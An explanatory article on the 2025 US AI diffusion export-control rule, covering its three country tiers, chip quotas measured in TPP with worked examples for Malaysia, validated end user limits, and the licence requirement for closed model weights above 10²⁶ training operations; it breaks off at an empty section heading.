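# The 2025 US AI diffusion rule: country tiers for AI chips and export controls on closed model weights

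## What the rule set out to control

The AI diffusion rule was a United States regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. Eighteen allies and partners kept nearly unrestricted access to the chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred from buying them. All other countries could buy chips up to fixed limits. The rule also required, for the first time, a licence to export the weights of the most capable "closed" models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published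 them.

BIS never enforced the rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last week in office, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the rule. It therefore matters mainly as a plan, with specific numbers, for how the US would let other countries obtain what they need to build advanced AI.

### Why chips and weights

An AI developer first writes the code for a model's structure, or architecture, which produces nothing useful until the model is trained. During training, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the resulting file of weights and enough computing power can then run the model.

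BIS explained its choice of targets in the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes a US regulation. Architectures and supporting code are poor targets because they are often already public or other developers can work them out. Training the strongest models takes large clusters of advanced chips, and over the previous decade leading developers had raised the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude. The weights are the product of that computing. Chip controls therefore affect who can train a leading model, while weight controls affect who can get one without training it.

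Chips and model weights behave very differently once they leave the country. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and they come through a narrow supply chain. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the rule, lists four "chokepoints" where the United States and its allies held a large technological lead: the chips themselves, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines, and the software for designing chips and machines. A government with that lead can ration chips, and if a shipment goes astray, it loses only that shipment.

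Model weights are stored as files, and BIS noted that anyone who steals them can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. One leak may do as much harm as a hundred, and limiting the number of copies would be pointless, so the rule mainly restricted who could hold weights and how securely, while it limited chips mainly by quantity.

Like software, chips can be used from a distance. A company in Beijing can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any across a border. This remote access troubled BIS for years, but the rule dealt with it only indirectly, through promises it required from the chips' owners. BIS deliberately put no new restriction on using AI models, even the strongest, through an app or a programming interface, and none on models whose weights anyone can download.

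### How a US export control works

The legal basis for the rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the act gives the President power over exports and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce does so in the Export Administration Regulations. Its power covers shipments out of the United States, "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country.

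Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number, or ECCN. The most powerful AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a, which covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they pack their computing power densely enough. The diffusion rule created a new number, 4E091, for closed model weights.

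Export controls also depend on the destination. BIS keeps lettered lists of countries, and each control applies to some of these lists. Country Group D:5, the one that comes up most often in this subject, contains the countries under a US arms embargo.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself operates. The control covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore but may not cover a Singaporean firm there. BIS repeated the requirement in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

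An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. A "presumption of approval" means the exporter will normally get the licence. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will refuse unless there is a strong reason to agree. A licence exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying. BIS can also approve a data centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", so its suppliers don't need a licence for each delivery.

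The diffusion rule required a licence to send top-end chips anywhere in the world, including to allies, then restored most of the freedom to export through conditional exceptions. For example, a buyer in an allied country had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not rent customers from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS had occasion to ask for that promise only because the licence requirement covered allies too.

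The last part is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to things made abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI policy documents, sets out two tests that a foreign-made chip of a listed type must meet to be covered. It meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. It meets the destination test if the seller knows that it is going to a place the regulation covers. Before 2025 the destination test covered mainly three groups of countries of concern, and the diffusion rule extended it to the whole world. A chip fabricated in Taiwan on American machinery and sold to a Brazilian buyer would now come under US licensing without ever having been in the United States.

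Gibson Dunn's lawyers doubted how far this reach went in practice, because they thought BIS had arguably issued such rules faster than it could enforce them abroad. That worry seems weaker for chips, which have few, well-known makers, than for model weights. The diffusion rule applied a similar provision to closed models trained anywhere on US-controlled chips, and the lawyers questioned whether foreign developers would hear of the US claim of jurisdiction, let alone submit to it.

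### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Its stated reasons were Chinese military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the technical thresholds and extended the chip controls to some 40 more countries, leaving out close partners. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for most of the added countries, but presume denial for Macau and countries under arms embargoes. The headquarters test described above dates from the same revision.

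The new licences for the Gulf states became a bargaining tool. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, US officials feared that Chinese institutions were reaching chips in such countries through cloud services or shell companies. They held back licences for the United Arab Emirates until G42, an Emirati technology company, had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner. The deal took months and frustrated most of those involved. The diffusion rule was an attempt to get similar results on a larger scale, through published terms that any country or company could read in advance.

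The rule was also much broader than earlier controls. In 2023 a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap that US controls left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep its controls as focused as possible. Fifteen months later it required a licence for every country. BIS said the earlier controls dealt with small quantities of chips reaching a few dangerous places, and that it now had to deal with large quantities reaching everywhere else.

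### What the rule was for

BIS gave three reasons in the preamble for regulating the spread of advanced AI. The first is that sending the strongest models abroad, or the means to produce them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in a friendly country with good controls of its own. The second is that the world will not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign organisations can obtain chips in quantity. The third is that the United States has to keep its technological lead, and its companies may need to build clusters and store models overseas to do so. The first reason favours keeping chips at home, while the other two favour exporting many of them. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to satisfy all three.

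BIS worried that AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, or serve foreign armies and surveillance agencies. It also hoped that if the strongest model weights and the largest computing clusters spread in stages, officials and developers would have time to learn the risks of each generation of models and work on safeguards before the next one spread.

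The White House fact sheet of 13 January 2025 put more weight on commerce and influence. It called for a world whose AI "runs on American rails" and warned against offshoring the technology. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in BIS's press release of the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. These aims can conflict. A large sale of chips to a Gulf state, for example, spreads American technology but also puts computing power outside the United States and its close allies.

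The rule's short life ran as follows:

- 13 January 2025: BIS released the rule, which took effect at once, though companies did not yet have to comply. From this day BIS counted chip exports against the new country limits, as it explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- 15 January 2025: the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
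- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.
- 15 May 2025: the compliance date for most of the rule passed without effect.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally removed most of the rule.

The rule stayed on the books for the eighteen months between the announcement and the removal, and GAO noted in May 2026 that it was still legally in force. A new regulation on remote access removed it, but BIS's (2026) press release for that regulation did not mention the removal. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) points out that two parts survived: an exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

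### Suppliers and the states outside

The diffusion rule is a good example of a supplier-led regime, in which those who control a scarce input decide who gets it and on what terms, without needing the consent of those left out. Washington chose the eighteen favoured partners and set limits for other countries that applied without their agreement.

This makes such a regime quick to set up, but states outside it have promised nothing. They can look for another seller, build their own industry or buy through a middleman. They may also accept the supplier's terms if they value access enough, and the rule offered inducements to do so. A government that signed an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security could double its country's chip limit, and a company that met US security standards could get its own allowance.

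Five questions help in judging how any regime of this kind is likely to fare, whether it concerns chips, weights or some older technology.

1. Does the supplier hold something that others cannot get elsewhere? In January 2025 the Biden administration thought so. The Carnegie Endowment commentary reports its view that China, still short of chips at home, could not export them in large numbers, and adds that this advantage might shrink as Chinese production grew.
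2. Are the ways round it covered? BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence. Renting was another way round, and theft is the obvious one for weights.
3. Do other suppliers go along? The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all hold important parts of the chip supply chain, and all four were among the eighteen. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over their companies' products, but a claim is easier to enforce with the local government's help.
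4. Do those outside have a reason to accept the terms? G42 did, since it wanted Nvidia's chips badly enough to give up Huawei's equipment. India and most members of NATO also found themselves in the middle group, and a government that thinks of itself as a friend may take a quota as an insult.
5. Does the supplier government keep to its own policy? Other states and companies have to spend money and political capital to meet its terms, and they will hesitate if the terms may vanish. On 30 January 2025 Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing, because it expected the new administration to keep enough of the rule to make the effort worthwhile. Fifteen weeks later the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it.

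## How the rule sorted countries and rationed chips

For each order of AI chips, a seller preparing for the rule had to establish whether the rule covered the chip, which country the chip was going to, and where the buyer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) had its headquarters. Depending on the answers, the seller could ship freely, ship within a quota, or expect a refusal.

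### A licence for every destination

The chip half of the rule consists of the worldwide licence requirement, exceptions to it, and policies for deciding licence applications.

The requirement covered the chips in ECCN 3A090.a, computers that contain them, and products in other categories with equivalent performance. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate the figures for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. TPP is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia advertised a speed of 1,978.9 for 8-bit numbers, so the H100's TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or 15,831, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4, while 5.92 was enough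 to bring a weaker chip under control.

A chip's advertised speed counts against a buyer's quota even if no customer reaches it. Patel and colleagues estimated that the H100's real maximum was more than 25 percent below Nvidia's figure. They hoped chip makers would stop exaggerating, because overstated speeds used up part of buyers' quotas.

The system did not cover chips below the thresholds. The most important of these was the H20, which Nvidia made for China. In *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk interview from the days around the rule's release, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation pointed out that anyone in the world could buy as many H20s as they wanted, though he understood that exporters had to notify BIS. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, expected developing countries that disliked the paperwork to buy H20s, because the chip is good at running models that someone else has trained.

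BIS also exempted powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, in practice gaming cards, for buyers outside Tier 3. Another exception let private factories receive chips to build into products or store before sale. Chips sent to a Malaysian plant that assembled servers for American customers would therefore not have counted against Malaysia's quota.

### The three groups

A supplement to the rule lists the members of Tier 1, the favoured group. Besides the United States, it names Canada, Australia and New Zealand; Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in Asia; and twelve European countries, namely the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland.

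Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this list includes America's closest intelligence partners, much of Western Europe and the places that hold key parts of the chip industry. He also notes that it leaves out Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal, all of them NATO members. He infers that being an ally was not enough, and that Washington wanted partners whose reexport controls and enforcement resembled its own. That would also explain why Singapore, a close security partner with a reputation as a transit point for smuggled chips, was placed in the middle group.

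Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, so the rule split the EU's single market. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) write in *Silent Saboteurs*, a note from the research firm Rhodium Group, that the rule set out no way to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. A government could get a larger quota by cooperating, but it would still face a quota unless Washington amended the Tier 1 list.

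Tier 3 was Macau plus Country Group D:5, which Patel and colleagues count as 23 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Tier 2 was everyone else, roughly 150 countries including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

### The headquarters test

A buyer could receive any quantity of chips without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, if it was located in a Tier 1 country and its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one. The buyer signed a single certification, covering all later shipments, in which it made the promise about renting and agreed not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group. The exporter had to file that certification with BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.

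The condition on the parent company had odd results. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, a Swedish car maker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. Sweden was in Tier 1, but BIS would have treated Volvo as Chinese and presumed denial wherever the chips were going. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) read the rule the same way. A Swiss bank that wanted chips for a data centre in Frankfurt would have faced a milder restriction. It could have bought them only through the channels open to Tier 2, even though the chips would never leave Germany.

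| Ultimate parent has its headquarters in | Chips going to Tier 1 | Chips going to Tier 2 | Chips going to Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Free after one certification | Licence, low-volume exception or validated end user status | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 | Licence, low-volume exception or national validated end user status | Licence, low-volume exception or national validated end user status | Presumption of denial |
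| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The headquarters test applies to whoever receives the chips, so it does not cover a tenant using chips that another company owns. Harithas cites a forecast that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If a Malaysian or American company owned the chips there, the headquarters test alone would not have stopped ByteDance from using them.

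### Country limits and small orders

A Tier 2 buyer without special status normally had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025 totalled 790 million TPP. After that, its policy was to deny applications. The limit equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,831 TPP each. Harithas puts the price of those chips at roughly $1.25 billion.

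Each country's allowance covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it all in 2025 could get nothing more by this route until 2028. Chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count toward it. BIS was to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

The rule did not divide a country's allowance among its buyers, so one large customer could take all of it. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cloud company could do so with a cluster of 13,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, an investment of around $1 billion. But reserving a share early would have been difficult because each application needed a purchase order or similar contract, BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, and the licence expired after one year instead of the usual four.

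A country could double its limit, to about 99,800 H100s, by making an arrangement with Washington. The list of countries with such arrangements was empty when BIS published the rule.

Under an exception for "low processing performance", each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted shipments from all sellers together and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a conglomerate's subsidiaries shared one allowance. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification. Exporters also had to give advance notice of any shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

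Patel and colleagues call this exception a loophole. Some smugglers may already have been buying in small lots, and they could continue, though with more of a paper trail. Counting purchases by ultimate parent company only helps if the seller can identify that parent, and Huawei had already used an elaborate network of shell companies to obtain chips and chip-making tools.

The exception relaxed controls for some countries. Since 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any quantity of these chips, and now they could buy 1,699 a year without one. The White House claimed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule streamlined licensing for large and small orders. This was partly true, but not for large orders from India, Brazil or Poland, where buyers had previously needed no licence.

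### Validated end users

BIS expected the big data centre operators to apply for validated end user status. It had offered this status to data centres since October 2024, and the diffusion rule used it to allocate chip quotas. Applicants had to meet many security and reporting conditions and get approval from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Each approved applicant got its own chip limit, which depended on which of the two kinds of status it held.

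**Universal** status was for companies with an ultimate parent in Tier 1, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. One approval covered data centres everywhere outside Tier 3. BIS set the limits as shares of all the controlled computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- at most 25 percent could be outside Tier 1;
- at most 7 percent could be in any one country outside Tier 1;
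- for companies with headquarters in the United States, at most 50 percent could be outside the United States.

An American company that owns the equivalent of 2 million H100s has to keep at least 1 million of them in the United States. It can place up to 500,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 140,000, or 7 percent of its total, in any one of them. Three countries at that limit would hold only 420,000, so the company needs at least four to use its full allowance. Once it reaches the limit in a country such as Malaysia, it has to add about thirteen chips elsewhere for each extra chip there.

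**National** status was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3, and it covered one country at a time. An Emirati firm that wanted to build in the Emirates and in Kenya needed two approvals. The limit was a fixed amount of computing power per company per country, which rose by the quarter:

| Quarter | Limit in millions of TPP | Limit in H100s (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 |
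| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These limits apply to the total a company may have installed, so a firm with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. From the second quarter of 2026, the limit was to grow by 791 million TPP every three months, so one approved company could have added about as much each quarter as an entire country was allowed over three years.

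The rule was inconsistent about what the company's government had to do. The section on applications stated that BIS "may" seek assurances from the government before granting national status, but the guidelines in a later supplement made a company from a Tier 2 country eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement". Harithas describes the assurance as strongly encouraged, while Patel and colleagues thought companies would likely need one. Under the guidelines, if either government ended the arrangement, BIS could also withdraw the company's status and stop universal validated end users from operating in that country.

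BIS also undertook, "as appropriate", to decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but it set no such period for national status.

### One country's chips, added up

Malaysia is a useful test, because it was in Tier 2 and had a very large number of data centres under construction. Assume that its government signs an arrangement with Washington that doubles the country limit. One company gets national status, three American cloud companies with universal status each own the equivalent of 2 million H100s and use their full 7 percent in Malaysia, and ten other buyers each take the maximum low-volume allowance in all three years. By the end of 2027 the country could lawfully have received:

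| Channel | Calculation | H100s | Counts against the country limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 2 × 790 million TPP | 99,802 | Yes |
| Low-volume exception | 10 buyers × 3 years × 1,699 | 50,970 | No |
| National validated end user | 5,064 million TPP | 319,874 | No |
| Universal validated end users | 3 companies × 7% of 2 million | 420,000 | No |
| Total | | 890,646 | |

Only 11 percent of the total counts against the country allocation, the limit that drew most of the attention. BIS measured how much of its allocation a country had used by adding up the chips licensed for that country, so low-volume shipments, which needed no licence, didn't count. Under the rule's explicit terms, chips for national validated end users don't affect the country allocation, and Patel and colleagues confirm that deliveries to universal validated end users didn't count either. Any number of H20s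 and gaming cards could be added to the total.

The total depends heavily on the assumed size of the three cloud companies' holdings. If they owned half as much, the total would fall by 210,000. Without the arrangement and all the validated end users, Malaysia would be left with about 101,000 H100s, made up of 49,901 under ordinary licences and 50,970 in small orders.

Ten unrelated buyers who each bought the maximum under the low-volume exception for three years would together receive slightly more chips than the standard country limit. The limit therefore most constrained local cloud companies, university consortia and ministries that wanted more than 1,699 H100s a year and could not or would not become validated end users.

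### Fixed limits and faster chips

BIS set the country and company limits in TPP, so they allow fewer chips as chips become more powerful. Harithas used SemiAnalysis data to convert between TPP and chip counts. His figures imply 36,000 TPP for Nvidia's B200 and 60,000 for the GB300, both from later generations than the H100.

| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,901 | 21,944 | 13,166 |
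| Country with a government arrangement | 99,802 | 43,888 | 26,333 |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 1,699 | 747 | 448 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 |

Harithas then extended the trend using the research group Epoch AI's finding that the performance of AI hardware doubled about every 1.9 years. At that rate, a country that waited until 2027 to buy would get about 6,400 of the latest chips for its whole allowance. He warned that the next generations might improve by more or less than this, and might come sooner or later than expected.

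The 13,166 GB300s and the 49,901 H100s have the same TPP, so on paper they do the same amount of work. The country's computing power shrinks only relative to everyone else's. An American company that replaces its chips one for one with a generation twice as fast doubles its computing power, while the Tier 2 country's fixed limit allows it no more than before.

The limits for universal validated end users avoided this problem because they were percentages. If Microsoft's total doubled, so did the amount it could put in Malaysia. A local rival with national status had a limit that rose until early 2027 and then stayed flat, while local companies with no status shared a limit that never rose. So even if BIS had administered every quota fairly, the American companies' share of the Tier 2 market would have tended to grow. Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon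 and Google. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, found it interesting that these companies opposed a rule that could eliminate many of their competitors. Goodrich answered that industries naturally resist new oversight, though he thought the rule might favour the largest cloud companies, since one licence let them operate around the world.

### Whom the limits would have bound

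The limits never applied, so every estimate of their effect compares them with the data centres that existed or that companies were planning in early 2025.

Analysts largely expected the big American companies to stay within the limits. Heim assumed that officials chose the 75 and 50 percent limits knowing that more than 75 percent of AI computing power was already in Tier 1 and more than half of it in the United States. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centres, expected all the major American cloud companies to stay comfortably within both limits for the next few years. The exception was Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Harithas thought this would probably take it over the 7 percent limit.

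Heim thought the percentages were meant to preserve this distribution. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) describes the rule as using computing power to shape where AI spreads. In the interview he mentioned wealthy countries, which might otherwise attract a growing share of the world's data centres. He gave the example of Saudi Arabia, where a Microsoft cluster could be no larger than 7 percent of everything Microsoft owned.

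Opinions differ more about the effect on Tier 2 itself. Goodrich thought the limits left plenty of room. The fastest supercomputer in the United States, which Lawrence Livermore uses to model nuclear weapons, had 44,000 graphics processors, and the rule let every Tier 2 country build a machine of about that size. Harithas agreed that 50,000 H100s looked substantial at first sight, since OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about half as many chips, and less capable ones. But he rejected the argument that the rule hardly mattered because most data centres were in Tier 1. He wrote that it overlooked the countries that were about to change that distribution.

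Malaysia was his main example. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and operators had designed nearly half of that for the AI chips that use the most power. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the AI portion could have held about 1.2 million H100s. The standard country limit would have filled 70 megawatts of it, and even the generous total in the worked example would have left about a quarter empty. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same TPP would have filled less.

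Harithas ranked India, with about 3 gigawatts planned, behind Malaysia. India's richest man, Mukesh Ambani, had just announced a single campus that would add about 3 more. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers was proposing a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City". Many of these plans would have shrunk or failed even without the BIS rule. Harithas concedes that most of the large Gulf projects had not yet broken ground.

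Harithas and the Rhodium Group analysts disagree about the Gulf. The analysts accept that the percentages would have had little immediate effect, but conclude that they seem to have been aimed at the growing ambitions of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Harithas lists the Emirates among the countries that might gain. The country had spent months negotiating deals such as Microsoft's partnership with G42, already had a memorandum of understanding with Washington, and was in a good position to obtain national status.

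Both can be right because they concern different limits. With national status, G42 could have installed up to 320,000 H100s at home by 2027, far more than it could expect under the old system of case-by-case licences. An American cloud company that wanted to move a large part of its business to Abu Dhabi would have run into the 7 percent limit. Much therefore depended on how readily four US departments would approve national applications. Goodrich expected many applicants to succeed and many to fail, but the rule was withdrawn before anyone could find out.

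Slow approvals could have done as much damage as refusals. Data centre developers borrow heavily and rely on rent to repay the loans. Harithas argued that a Malaysian developer waiting for national status, with empty halls and interest to pay, would probably lease them to an American company that already had universal status. Patel and colleagues, using data on existing and planned data centres, similarly concluded that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, since demand would move to Tier 1 or to American companies operating abroad. Developers with big projects in places like Johor, in southern Malaysia, would bear much of the loss.

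The quotas were large in total. If all of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries had used their standard limits, they would have bought about 7.5 million H100s. By comparison, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia has sold about 2 million H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. But most Tier 2 countries would have bought few chips or none, and the rule gave them no way to transfer unused allowances to Malaysia or India. The country limits would therefore have tightly constrained a handful of countries and had little effect on the rest.

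### The limits beside the data centres of 2026

Goodrich's comparison with the Livermore supercomputer was soon out of date. By March 2026 Colossus 2, a data centre the AI company xAI built in Tennessee, had computing power equal to about 280,000 H200s, according to a comparison in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Colossus 2 had more than five times the computing power that the standard limit allowed a whole country over three years. A national validated end user could have had 120,000 H100s in March 2026, less than half as many as Colossus 2. That limit would not have passed Colossus 2's 280,000 until January 2027, even if the site had stopped growing.

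IAPS also compares the data centres that American companies were expected to complete in 2026 with the maximum number of H200s that a January 2026 US rule would let China buy. A Chinese developer with access to that many chips would approach the size of one of these data centres. CNAS estimated the maximum at nearly 900,000 H200s, counting equivalent AMD chips. The worked example for Malaysia, with a government arrangement and four validated end users, came to 891,000 for the whole country.

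An American cloud company with universal status could have built a data center the size of Colossus 2, or 280,000 H100s, in a Tier 2 country only if it made up no more than 7 percent of the company's total computing power. The company would have needed the equivalent of at least 4 million H100s in total, or a little over a million GB300s.

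## The licence requirement for closed model weights

Under the new control list entry, ECCN 4E091, whether a company could have a particular closed model's weights depended almost entirely on where its ultimate parent was headquartered. BIS set no quotas for model weights.

### Which models the entry covered

The entry covers the weights, which BIS calls "parameters", of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", meaning individual calculations. The total includes calculations for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, but not those for collecting and curating the data.

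A technical note shows how to count the operations for a single layer of a network with N weights. Running one item of data forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes 4N more, so training on D items takes 6ND operations. Developers use the same formula as a rough guide for whole language models, where each item is a token (a word or part of one). A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

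BIS expected the country limits to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but a Tier 2 country that put its whole standard allowance of chips in one cluster could have trained a model big enough to fall under 4E091. An H100's TPP of 15,831 amounts to about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a cluster runs at a third of that speed in practice, the 10²⁶ operations at the 4E091 threshold take about 3.5 million chip-days. The country's cluster would need about 70 days. A buyer with one year's low-volume allowance, 1,699 H100s, would need more than five years.

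BIS treated the computing power used to train a model as a reasonable proxy for what the model can do. For a given architecture, capability rises with computing power, and developers set a computing budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if any became available. It saw no point in a lower threshold because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too. BIS based its view of the danger above the threshold on technical experts across the government, who agreed that the next generation of models would make threatening activities significantly easier.

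A developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on text written by a large one, a technique called distillation. BIS therefore required that if more than ten percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it.

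Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁵, a fifth of which are spent training on unpublished text generated by the first. Neither reaches the threshold alone. But the counting rule adds the first model's operations to the second's, so the smaller model has a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ and needs a licence, while the larger one doesn't.

### Published weights and the moving threshold

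US export law generally leaves alone technology that its owner has published, and the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that this is why 4E091 did not control open-weight models. The exclusion also covered models that others derived from published ones. A hospital could fine-tune an open model on its own records, keep the result private, and still fall outside the control. It lost the exclusion only if its extra training exceeded the higher of two figures: 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of a second number that depended on the best published model. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself is the binding text.)

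BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their better algorithms secret. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the big developers lack the expertise for, such as many of the leading translation applications. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep watching.

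BIS set the second number because nobody has a reason to steal or divert a closed model if anyone can download a stronger open one, so a licence requirement for the closed model would achieve nothing. The entry therefore excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model. "Match" meant equal performance on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and the calculation had to assume the most efficient published training methods. BIS added that the number should not fall as methods improved.

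In effect, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The table applies this threshold to a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Resulting threshold | Extra training allowed on a published model | Closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Controlled |
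| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Controlled |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled |

The entry exempts some closed models above 10²⁶ operations, but the test compares numbers of operations, not capability. Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm, told its clients that the exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, and BIS described the clause in the same way in its preamble. However, a model trained with more operations can be less capable. Suppose it would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best open model. A developer with poor methods who used 3 × 10²⁶ on a weaker model would still need a licence to export it. A developer with excellent secret methods could use 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train a model stronger than any published one, and export it without a licence. The second case is more serious, since BIS thought that secret algorithms explained part of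 the closed models' lead.

An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tested AI models), or it could ask BIS for a formal ruling. The entry names no benchmarks for comparing a closed model with the best open one. The National Law Review warned that companies might find this comparison very difficult, and recommended that those that did request a ruling.

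### Who could receive a copy

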